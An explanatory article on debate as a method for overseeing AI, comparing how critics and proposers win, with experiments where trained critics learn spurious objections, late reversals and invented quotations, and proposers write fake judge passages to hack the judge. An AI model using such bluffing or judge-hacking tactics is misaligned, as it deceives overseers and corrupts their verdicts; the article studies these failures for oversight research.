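# The asymmetry between criticizing and defending long plans in AI debate

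## How a debate over a plan works and how its judge can go wrong

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check unaided. One AI proposes an answer or a plan, another AI looks for faults in it, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the proposal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. Most experiments since then have used reading comprehension, mathematics, code or logic puzzles, where the experimenters know the right answer. It is much less clear whether debate can also separate good plans from bad ones when a plan has many steps and the judge could not have written it.

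### Why a weaker overseer would want a debate

To train an AI with rewards, someone has to tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) sorts tasks by how hard that is. A person can label a photograph, so an AI can learn the task by imitation. Few people could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone who watches one can say whether it went well, and that is enough to train on. For harder tasks, a person cannot grade the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to see. The blog post that accompanied the paper gives the examples of an agent that handles computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. A second AI could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether the flaw is real, so somebody has to be able to answer the objection, and somebody else to answer that answer.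 Debate turns this series of objections and answers into a game.

The proposer is the AI that puts forward and defends the proposal, and the critic is the AI that examines it. Their rewards sum to zero, so one gains exactly what the other loses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training in which an AI judge supplies the reward, the judge is told to give the win to the proposer if the proposer's original answer is correct and to the critic if it is incorrect, and to ignore persuasive language. The judge should thus reward correctness, but it has no answer key and must rely on its own opinion. In practice, the proposer earns its reward whenever the judge believes the proposal is right, and the critic whenever the judge believes it is wrong. Most of the trouble with debate comes from the gap between what is correct and what the judge believes.

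Under the 2018 rules, neither agent has the fixed job of attacking. Both agents state an answer, possibly the same one, then alternate short statements, and the judge picks the agent who said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues thought this freedom mattered because it left no player whose reward depended on fooling the judge. Later work often fixes the roles, which suits an overseer deciding whether to follow a single plan. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps some of the freedom by letting the critic agree with the proposer's solution or dispute it. A critic rewarded only for rejections does not have that choice. To isolate the critic's contribution, the study compares debate with "consultancy", in which the proposer argues for its solution and no critic replies.

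The original proposal uses debate to train AIs. Two AIs debate many times, each verdict becomes a reward, and training adjusts both towards whatever wins. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of the debates. After training, the AI can give its opening answer without a debate, which works if sound opening answers were the ones that won in training. For an AI that acts in the world, such as one operating a robot, Irving and colleagues proposed a separate debate over each action, because the AI can only work out an action after taking the previous one.

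Debate can also check a single finished output, and the verdict decides whether anyone acts on it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, combined the two uses in a 2025 sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the sketch, an AI research agent works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. Debates over its answers and actions, such as whether a step was the right next one, supply the reward for continued training. The finished paper then goes through several more debates, and the developers use it only if it survives all of them.

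The harm from a mistaken verdict depends on how the debate is used. In a one-off check, one bad plan is adopted or one good plan is rejected. In training, random errors by the judge mostly slow learning, but debaters learn to exploit errors that run in a predictable direction.

### A debate over a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, and the judge favours Bali because it sounds warmer. A trip to Bali is a small plan, and for the rest of the exchange Bob is its proposer and Alice its critic. She objects: "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time." The judge had not thought of the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

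If the debate had ended with Alice's objection, the judge would have rejected a good trip. Now suppose the flight leaves in ten days. Bob's reply then fails, as the judge can see by comparing two numbers, and without Alice's objection the judge would have accepted an impossible trip. This is why the debate ends when one of the agents no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

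The debate leaves out much of what could be said about the trip, such as how the beaches compare or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show a human, and a debate follows a single path down it, with both agents choosing their moves as well as they can. An agent that switches to a new line of argument loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Hawaii" instead of bringing up the passport, she would have conceded that Bali was better than Alaska.

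For the same reason, a debater needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps debates short and suits a plan that needs every step to work. It suits a case built on many weak pieces of evidence less well, since the case could still hold if one piece were wrong. Here Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

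### The founding hope

The central claim of the 2018 proposal is that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, a dishonest proposer must keep a false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The best strategy for both agents is then to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. In *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of right and wrong solutions annotated by experts, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) restate it as the hypothesis that, in many domains, finding the flaw in an incorrect statement is easier than directly verifying a correct one.

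The hope also depended on the debaters being able to narrow their dispute to a single step. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below some enormous number *x*. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also say how many lie below *x*/2, and subtraction then gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty rounds. Irving and colleagues imagine the same procedure for a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The critic names a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to one inference simple enough for the judge to check. Because the critic has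 committed to the *first* mistake, it cannot switch to another if that lemma turns out to be sound.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives this hope a precise form. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on a question *q* after the proposer has said *x* and the critic has replied *y*, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The proposer can win a debate of this length if

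∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some *x* that the judge accepts whatever *y* the critic comes up with. Longer debates add further alternating turns. Irving and colleagues proved that if the judge can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation, perfectly played debates of modest length can still settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though perhaps only in an astronomical amount of time. A judge who checks one AI's answer with no opponent present reaches only the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

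They offered the theorem as an analogy. The formula's "whatever *y*" assumes that the critic can find a damaging objection if one exists. If the critic cannot find it, the judge accepts the proposal. The formula also assumes that *H* returns the right verdict on each finished exchange. If a worthless *y* can turn *H* to 0, the judge rejects a proposal that deserved to pass.

The paper's one machine experiment used handwritten digits rather than plans. Two agents saw a digit and argued for different readings of it by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier, which judged from those pixels alone. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a liar chose the six pixels between them, and the liar had to declare the false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. The liar's wins were concentrated in games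 where it falsely claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the rules let agents reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest agent that knew the digit was not an 8 could not prove it by pointing to the blank space where part of the 8 should have been.

### Two ways for the judge to err

A false acceptance occurs when the judge accepts a wrong proposal, and a false rejection when the judge rejects a correct one. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. Research on prover-verifier games, a neighbouring field in which a powerful AI tries to convince a weaker but trusted checker, has terms for the absence of these errors. Recchia and colleagues explain that such a game is sound if no prover can convince the checker of a wrong answer, and complete if a suitable prover can always convince it of a correct one.

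An overseer can avoid ever rejecting a good design by approving every design, including the bad ones, or can block every bad design by refusing them all and getting nothing from the good ones. Paul Christiano described this choice in an October 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. In his example, an AI wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The overseers can approve the design and find out whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they do not understand the argument. Christiano pointed out that if they refuse, they permanently give up a large space of things that the AI could do.

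Christiano proposed debate as a middle course between the two. A second AI explains what is wrong with the design, and the first AI may show that the criticism is mistaken. If the critic could choose any line of attack and still did not win, that suggests none would have worked.

How many good plans a judge should be willing to reject to avoid approving bad ones depends on the stakes. "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," Irving and colleagues wrote, which argues for a strict judge. They also recognised that developers are less likely to use debate if it makes their systems weaker, as a judge who rejects most good plans would.

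UK AISI's strict rule that a paper must survive every one of several debates can reject many sound papers. Suppose, in an invented example, that a single debate passes a sound paper 95% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. If the debates erred independently, ten in a row would pass about six of every million flawed papers, but would reject 40% of the sound ones. Real debates would probably not err independently, because a critic that cannot find a flaw in the first debate will tend to miss it in the tenth. Repetition therefore protects less against flawed papers than this calculation suggests.

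A judge can also go wrong without being biased or careless. Christiano's main worry in the interview was that, even with human biases set aside, debates might favour answers that are easy to defend over answers that are accurate. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads an incomplete document on a complex topic and has to argue for the word most likely to come next. The AI may recognise the most likely word from patterns that it cannot put into an argument, but have a ready argument for another word. Training by debate could then teach it to give the other word. Similarly, if a planner's best plans rest on patterns it cannot put into an argument, training by debate could teach it to propose other plans that it can defend more easily.

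A judge is prone to two errors with long plans, rejecting good ones and accepting bad ones. Every step has assumptions, omissions and ways to go wrong, so a critic rewarded for getting the plan rejected can always find something to object to. A judge that cannot tell a fatal objection from a trivial or false one will then reject good plans. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. A long plan also has more places where a fatal flaw can go unnoticed. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the flaw, though both may know it exists. The critic then has nothing definite to show the judge, and the judge accepts a bad plan. Teaching the judge to discount vague objections makes it less likely to reject good plans but more likely to accept bad ones, because a critic that suspects a flaw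 it cannot locate can offer only a vague objection.

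## How a critic trained to win gets correct proposals rejected

Under the rules researchers have mostly used to train debaters, a critic responding to a proposer's plan has four advantages, even when the plan is sound.

The critic is rewarded only for votes to reject the proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, the judge votes eight times on each debate, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that acknowledges that a plan is sound can expect a reward close to zero, but it would receive 0.125 for an objection that sways a single vote.

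The critic also reads the plan before it chooses an attack, so it can fit the attack to this particular text and this particular judge. Let *J*(*a*, *c*) be the judge's probability of accepting plan *a* after reading critique *c*. Against a critic that plays perfectly, the plan is worth

*V*(*a*) = the minimum of *J*(*a*, *c*) over all possible critiques *c*.

If the judge saw through every bad objection, *V* would be close to 1 for any sound plan. A real judge falls for some of them, and the minimum is set by the objection most likely to fool the judge. This hurts long plans more than short answers. In an invented example where each possible objection to a sound proposal has a 3% chance of being one that fools the judge, an answer open to five objections has a 14% chance of facing at least one that works, while a plan open to fifty has a 78% chance. The calculation assumes that the objections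 are independent and that the critic knows which of them will work. An untrained critic doesn't know this, but it can learn over thousands of debates before the same judge.

A single unanswered objection may be enough to get a plan rejected, so the proposer has to answer every one. Justifying a step may take a page, even though the critic needs only a sentence to call it unjustified. The critic may also speak last. If the debate is just a proposal and a critique, the proposer never gets to reply. If it has four turns, the proposer can reply, but the critic then speaks again and can raise a new objection that goes unanswered.

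### Harsh critiques and late reversals

An experiment from July 2026 shows what critics learn to do with these advantages. Researchers in MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, used the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. They trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, to play both proposer and critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model, and in a second set of runs Qwen judged as well. Some debates ended after the critique, while others had four turns, with a rebuttal from the proposer and a reply from the critic. For comparison, the researchers also trained one proposer that faced the judge without a critic and another that they rewarded directly for correct answers. They expected the first to learn least and the second to learn most.

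With the Llama judge, the runs came out in that order, with both kinds of debate in between. But after about fifty training steps of the four-turn debates, the judge's verdicts agreed with the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more of the correct proposals. With Qwen as judge, the decline was slower and smaller, although Qwen could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

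The transcripts show that the critics learned to attack every proposal in the harshest terms, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. False or immaterial objections that a critic makes because they persuade the judge are called spurious critiques. In the four-turn debates, the critics also learned to say in their opening turn that the proposal looked correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. They then declared the proposal wrong in their last turn, after the proposer had used its only reply.

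Oddly, the proposals kept getting better. This can happen because the researchers ran eight debates on each question and reinforced each proposal according to how much better or worse it did than the average of the eight. A judge that rejects almost everything also lowers that average. Suppose it accepts 10% of correct proposals and 3% of wrong ones, and four of the eight are correct. The average is 6.5%, so a correct proposal comes out 3.5 points above it and a wrong one 3.5 points below. If the judge accepted 90% and 30%, the gap on each side would be 30 points. The harsh judge gives a much weaker signal, but it still favours correct proposals. If the critic got every proposal rejected, all eight would score the same and the training would have no signal.

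The experiment was small, with only one random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for the debates than into those for the lone proposer. DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and suggests that this may be why the researchers cut its private reasoning to 768 tokens. These doubts mostly concern how much debate helped the proposer. The rise in false rejections does not depend on the comparison with the lone proposer, and it appeared with both judges.

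### A harder test at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind team chose problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination that its model could not yet solve reliably. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and each side could reason privately before writing the part that the judge saw. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept unchanged. The judge solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that and soon passed it. The team warned the judge in its instructions that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

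Without a critic, the judge accepted too many solutions. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write passages as if by the judge, or by a critic who had found no fault. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The team tried to help the judge without adding a critic, by having the proposer write in short numbered steps or by showing the judge two solutions side by side. Both did worse than the plain version.

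With a critic, accuracy rose and stayed up. At its best, the proposer solved 74.7% of the problems held out from training, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team used the true answers as the reward. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training without a critic and training on the true answers, or 45%. The team cares more that the accuracy lasted, because a developer who trains on tasks without known answers cannot tell when to stop training. The two-point gain compares four pooled runs with a critic to three runs without one. The team warns that its statistics overstate the certainty, since attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

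The critic evidently kept the judge from accepting so many wrong solutions, but it is harder to tell how many correct ones the judge rejected as a result. The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one. But it combines both kinds of error, so a judge that grew stricter, accepting fewer wrong solutions and rejecting more correct ones, could produce the same stable number.

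Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to quibble with the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers were supposed to be real or complex, which won occasional votes but seldom a majority. It had also learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. These complaints are more troublesome because they were often true. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer, just as a plan can lack a justification at some point and still work. To be certain, the judge would have had to work out the answer itself, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

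One transcript shows a critic attacking a correct solution. The problem asks for which *x* the numbers log₂*x*, 1 + log₄*x* and log₈4*x* form a geometric sequence, and the proposer answers 64 and 1/4. The critic replies that the proposer contradicted itself by using the rule for such sequences in a case it had set aside. The judge works through the algebra, finds no contradiction and accepts the solution. The critic could have made a better quibble about *x* = 1/4, which gives the sequence −2, 0, 0, because some textbooks do not allow a geometric sequence to have a ratio of zero.

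Telling the critic to be honest made no difference to its behaviour after training. In one version of the prompt, the team called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered. In another, they asked for the strongest case against the solution and told the critic to direct the judge to the part most worth checking if it found no error. The reward was the same under both prompts.

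### Limiting what the critic can write

All of these results come from debates in which the critic had to be brief. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, the length swayed the judge, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem. According to the blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. A critic that wins too often can therefore ruin the training, but the MATS proposers kept improving despite their critics, so this does not always happen.

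To address this, the team limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Private reasoning remained unlimited. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game. At 100 words the game stabilized. When the team matched critics and proposers from different stages of training, the critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the proposer at about 40%. The team now thinks that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge by default unless something restrains them.

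A critic can expose a real error in a hundred words. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and assumed that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic pointed out that the sum could never be that low, because at that value a cubic equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

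Other errors take longer to explain. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the 150-word limit may also prevent some substantive critiques, in which case the judge will accept solutions with subtle flaws. This would probably matter more for plans than for competition problems. A flaw in a plan may depend on a delivery date in one step, a staffing assumption in another and a deadline much later, and a critic could use most of its words saying where they are.

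### Letting the proposer answer

An overseer can also restrain the critic by letting the proposer reply. The DeepMind team found that this didn't help its normal judge, because the judge was already coping without it. The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its answers under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critics mostly bluffed, and the weakened judge often believed them. The critics invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote their accusations in capitals.

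Rebuttals helped a good deal here. The judge's verdicts stayed most accurate when the proposer could reply to the critique, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and rebuttals produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and critiques alone.

In one of these debates, the proposer correctly solved *x*^*y* = *y*^*x* with *y* = ¾*x*. The critic didn't name an error, but urged the judge to look hard at a derivative in the middle of the argument. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. Without that reply, the judge would have had a hint that something was wrong and little ability to check it.

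In their rebuttals, the proposers, like the critics, used bold type, capitals and accusations against their opponent. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematical details once it had both sides' arguments. The team sees this as tentative evidence for longer debates, but admits that neither side learned to argue as the team had hoped.

Rebuttals appear to matter less when the debaters are untrained. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested such debaters on code and logic problems, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals left the quality of the judge's verdicts essentially unchanged. The two findings are compatible because an untrained critic has never been rewarded for bluffing and, if anything, tends to agree too readily, so a rebuttal has less to correct.

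### Whether to train the critic at all

If training teaches critics to bluff, developers could train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this option in 2026 by imitating training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by giving the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then imitate a better-trained proposer by taking the solution the judge rated highest out of several, and a better-trained critic by taking the most damaging of several critiques.

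This is best-of-*N* selection. If one draws *n* times from a pool of *N* solutions, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that the judge rates highest, the probability of ending up with the solution of rank *k* (where rank *N* is the judge's favourite) is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*. The second removes cases where every draw ranks below *k*. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's top-ranked solution is drawn 18% of the time, and at least one of its top five is drawn 65% of the time. As *n* grows, the outcome depends more on the judge's ranking, including its mistakes.

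The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect and also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, the extra rounds helped more than letting the proposer think for a similar amount of extra text.

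However, choosing the most damaging critique made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggests that the benefit came mainly from using many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of a solution improved accuracy a lot, and using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

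One of Arcadia's examples shows that such a selection can reward a critique that makes a false claim. A program uses a short formula to compute how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critique tries several small cases, finds no failure and still declares the formula almost certainly wrong. The judge gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. A more damaging critique takes the network with a centre and two tips and states that the right answer is 4, where the formula gives 6. The judge's probability drops to zero. Arcadia counts this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail in this case, but the right answer is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one tip, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other tip then takes three more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program but relied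 on a wrong number to do so, and an equally confident wrong number could get a correct program rejected.

The DeepMind team, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In its preliminary experiments, proposers trained against a frozen critic did no better than proposers trained with no critic, and sometimes did worse.

Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. In Arcadia's experiments, the proposer picks from fifty finished solutions to one question. It never faces the same critic over thousands of debates, so it cannot learn what that critic overlooks, as a proposer in real training can. Best-of-*N* selection also cannot produce a habit that helps on every question, such as writing in capitals. Arcadia acknowledges this limit, and the DeepMind results suggest that it is serious. In runs on a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge carried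 over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. The team suggests this is because a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while the mathematics differs.

The choice of models may also matter. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. A frozen critic can meet these conditions with one judge and fail them with another. Arcadia does not consider its own result conclusive, because the method becomes too noisy to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic.

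### Proposed changes to the rules

The MATS researchers suggested two fixes. The critic could receive a large penalty whenever the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, and both sides could write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. The researchers did not know whether such changes would keep working or whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones.

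Penalising spurious critiques is difficult because the judge who must identify them is the one they were meant to fool. Suppose a bluff gets a correct proposal rejected with probability *p*, for a reward of 1, and the judge recognises it as a bluff with probability *s*, for a penalty of *F*. If keeping quiet earns no reward, bluffing is worthwhile as long as *p* > *sF*. A large enough penalty deters bluffing even if the judge rarely catches it. But if the judge also mistakes a real objection for a bluff with probability *e*, the critic does better to keep quiet about a real flaw whenever the chance of winning by raising it is below *eF*. A higher penalty therefore reduces false rejections but risks more false acceptances, and it works well only if the judge catches bluffs far more often than it penalises real objections.

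*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 forum post about the MATS project, draws on policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and colleges, to address the problem of the last word. Speakers in policy debate may introduce new arguments only in their early speeches. In later speeches they can only develop arguments already made, and judges should ignore any new ones. The side that proposes a change speaks first and last, and in return it has to prove its case.

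Ethan Elasky, who works on debate for AI safety, replied with rules for AI debaters. Either side could give up part of its reward for another round, so that a proposer who faced a new argument in the last turn could answer it. The judge could also disregard any argument that a debater could have made earlier, unless it responds to something new. This would rule out the late reversals of the MATS critics, and a judge can probably recognise a late argument more easily than a false one. Elasky also favoured having both sides speak at the same time, but noted that they could still save their best arguments for the final speech, so the rule against late arguments would still be needed.

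Elasky added that a critic has no reason to concede unless it is rewarded for conceding. The DeepMind team had tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, but those runs did no better than training without a critic. David Africa, a former champion debater, was sceptical about borrowing from human debate at all. He pointed out that human debaters adapt to whatever their judges reward, for example by speaking very fast or misusing impressive phrases.

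A more direct fix would be to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether that is to accept or reject the proposal. The DeepMind team tried this on problems with known answers, using solutions from a proposer that it did not train. When the team rewarded the critic for judging solutions correctly itself, the critic became reasonably good at telling right from wrong. When the reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. The method also requires knowing the correct answers, which nobody does for a long plan.

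### If only the proposer is deployed

The DeepMind team argues in the blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a critic may lie without defeating the purpose of training, because developers use only the proposer's first response afterwards. The team compares the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. Facing such an opponent forces the proposer to write a solution that is overwhelmingly convincing from the start.

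Some of the results support this. The MATS proposals improved while the critiques became less honest. In another DeepMind experiment, the team told the proposer to give wrong answers and told the critic to mislead the judge by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. The proposer soon ignored its instruction because correct answers earned more reward. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors in front of the weakened judge, whose verdicts got worse. The proposer's peak accuracy was still about the same as in ordinary debates.

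But in both the MATS and the DeepMind experiments, the proposer and critic are one model with two prompts. Practice in fabricating quotations changes the same weights that produce the proposals, so developers who keep the proposer also keep whatever the critic has learned. The DeepMind team mentions that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate models would take twice the memory. Africa worried more broadly that training a model to behave like an aggressive debater could give it bad tendencies elsewhere, which neither experiment tested for.

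The argument also applies only to debates used for training. If an overseer uses a debate to decide whether to carry out a plan, as UK AISI's sketch does for finished research papers, the critic is deployed alongside the proposer, and a false rejection stops a good plan. The DeepMind team itself suggests that, to catch bad behaviour, developers could train their models by debate and then sometimes run full debates on the models' work. The critic in those debates would have learned to object to nearly everything.

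## Which way judges err when nobody has been trained to win

Models that have not been trained to win votes mostly err by accepting flawed solutions. They do this both as critics and as judges, and judges are particularly prone to it after reading the proposer's own explanation.

The most detailed measurements come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, who set up debates between models without training any of them. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic read it and said whether it agreed. Both then wrote two rounds of simultaneous speeches before a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. On the programming tasks, the researchers told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge found correct, so it had little reason to bluff.

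The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer was correct if it matched the one correct grid. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where no critic replies. They also tried shorter versions in which the judge saw only the solution, or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

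They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on wrong and correct solutions. For wrong solutions, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the solutions the judge rejects that are wrong and *R* is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly even when most solutions are correct. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five combinations of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

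The table shows where the gains came from. It gives each kind of error as a percentage of all verdicts, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
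| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

In the first three rows, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections stayed about the same. Percentages of all verdicts make the judges look more careful than they were, because most of the solutions were correct. About 40% of Opus 4.6's solutions were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 70% of the wrong ones in consultancy and still accepted 47% in debate. It rejected about 4% of the correct solutions in consultancy and 1% in debate.

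The same judge was much less lenient when it saw a solution without any explanation. It tried to work out the puzzle's rule itself, sometimes got it slightly wrong, and rejected about a third of the correct solutions. The proposer's explanation nearly eliminated these false rejections but made the judge accept more wrong solutions. A critic that is allowed to agree can also prevent false rejections. The judge accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions when it saw the critic's opening statement than when it saw the solution alone, mostly because the critic agreed that they were correct.

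Some of the leniency may come from the judge's instructions. On the programming problems, the researchers told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt and to reject a program only if it could name an input that makes the program fail.

These counts also depend on the answer key being correct. In the team's earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of the wrong programs after a debate and 30% after reading the program alone. The researchers traced this to faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January. The test accepted only nine, so the judge was marked wrong for accepting programs that did what the task asked.

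### Why critics approve flawed solutions

The critics in the study were also lenient. Depending on the model, they approved between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions and objected to between 1% and 16% of the correct ones.

To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus classify the reasoning in a sample of the transcripts. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic approved a wrong solution, the critic had accepted the proposer's rule, or its way of dividing up the problem, and checked the solution against that instead of against the problem itself. Nobody checked these labels against a human reader's, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

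In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output grid consists of four quarters, each a copy or mirror image of the input. In consultancy, the judge rechecked rows the proposer had checked, found that they matched, and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells. The judge never tested the claim on an example in the puzzle that would have refuted it. In the debate over the same puzzle, the critic objected that the input appeared twice in the proposed grid, then dropped the point. The judge pursued it anyway, saw that the input appears only once in every example, and rejected the solution.

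A plan also comes with a framing, and a critic that adopts it would check whether each step follows from the one before, but might not ask whether these are the right steps or whether something is missing. Elasky and his co-authors did not test plans, but they hypothesize that critics could bring out the hidden assumptions in a scientific proposal.

When the critics did object to correct solutions, it was usually by mistake. In one programming problem, the critic traced the program by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program prints −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same faulty calculation. Such objections were much rarer on the puzzles. The researchers attribute this to the puzzles' worked examples, which soon contradict a made-up rule, whereas a made-up run of a program looks plausible to anyone who does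 not run it. Plans probably resemble programs in this respect, since an objection to a plan is often a prediction about what would go wrong if someone carried it out.

### When a critic improves the verdict

Whether a critic helped depended on how much better it was than the judge at classifying solutions, and on whether the judge checked its claims. The critics in the first three rows of the table classified solutions clearly better than their judges did from the solution alone. In the last two rows, critic and judge were about equally good. All five critic models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but only three helped, so that ability doesn't explain why some critics helped and others didn't.

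The researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, which also played proposer and critic. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3, as one would expect if the critic mainly supplies an ability that the judge lacks.

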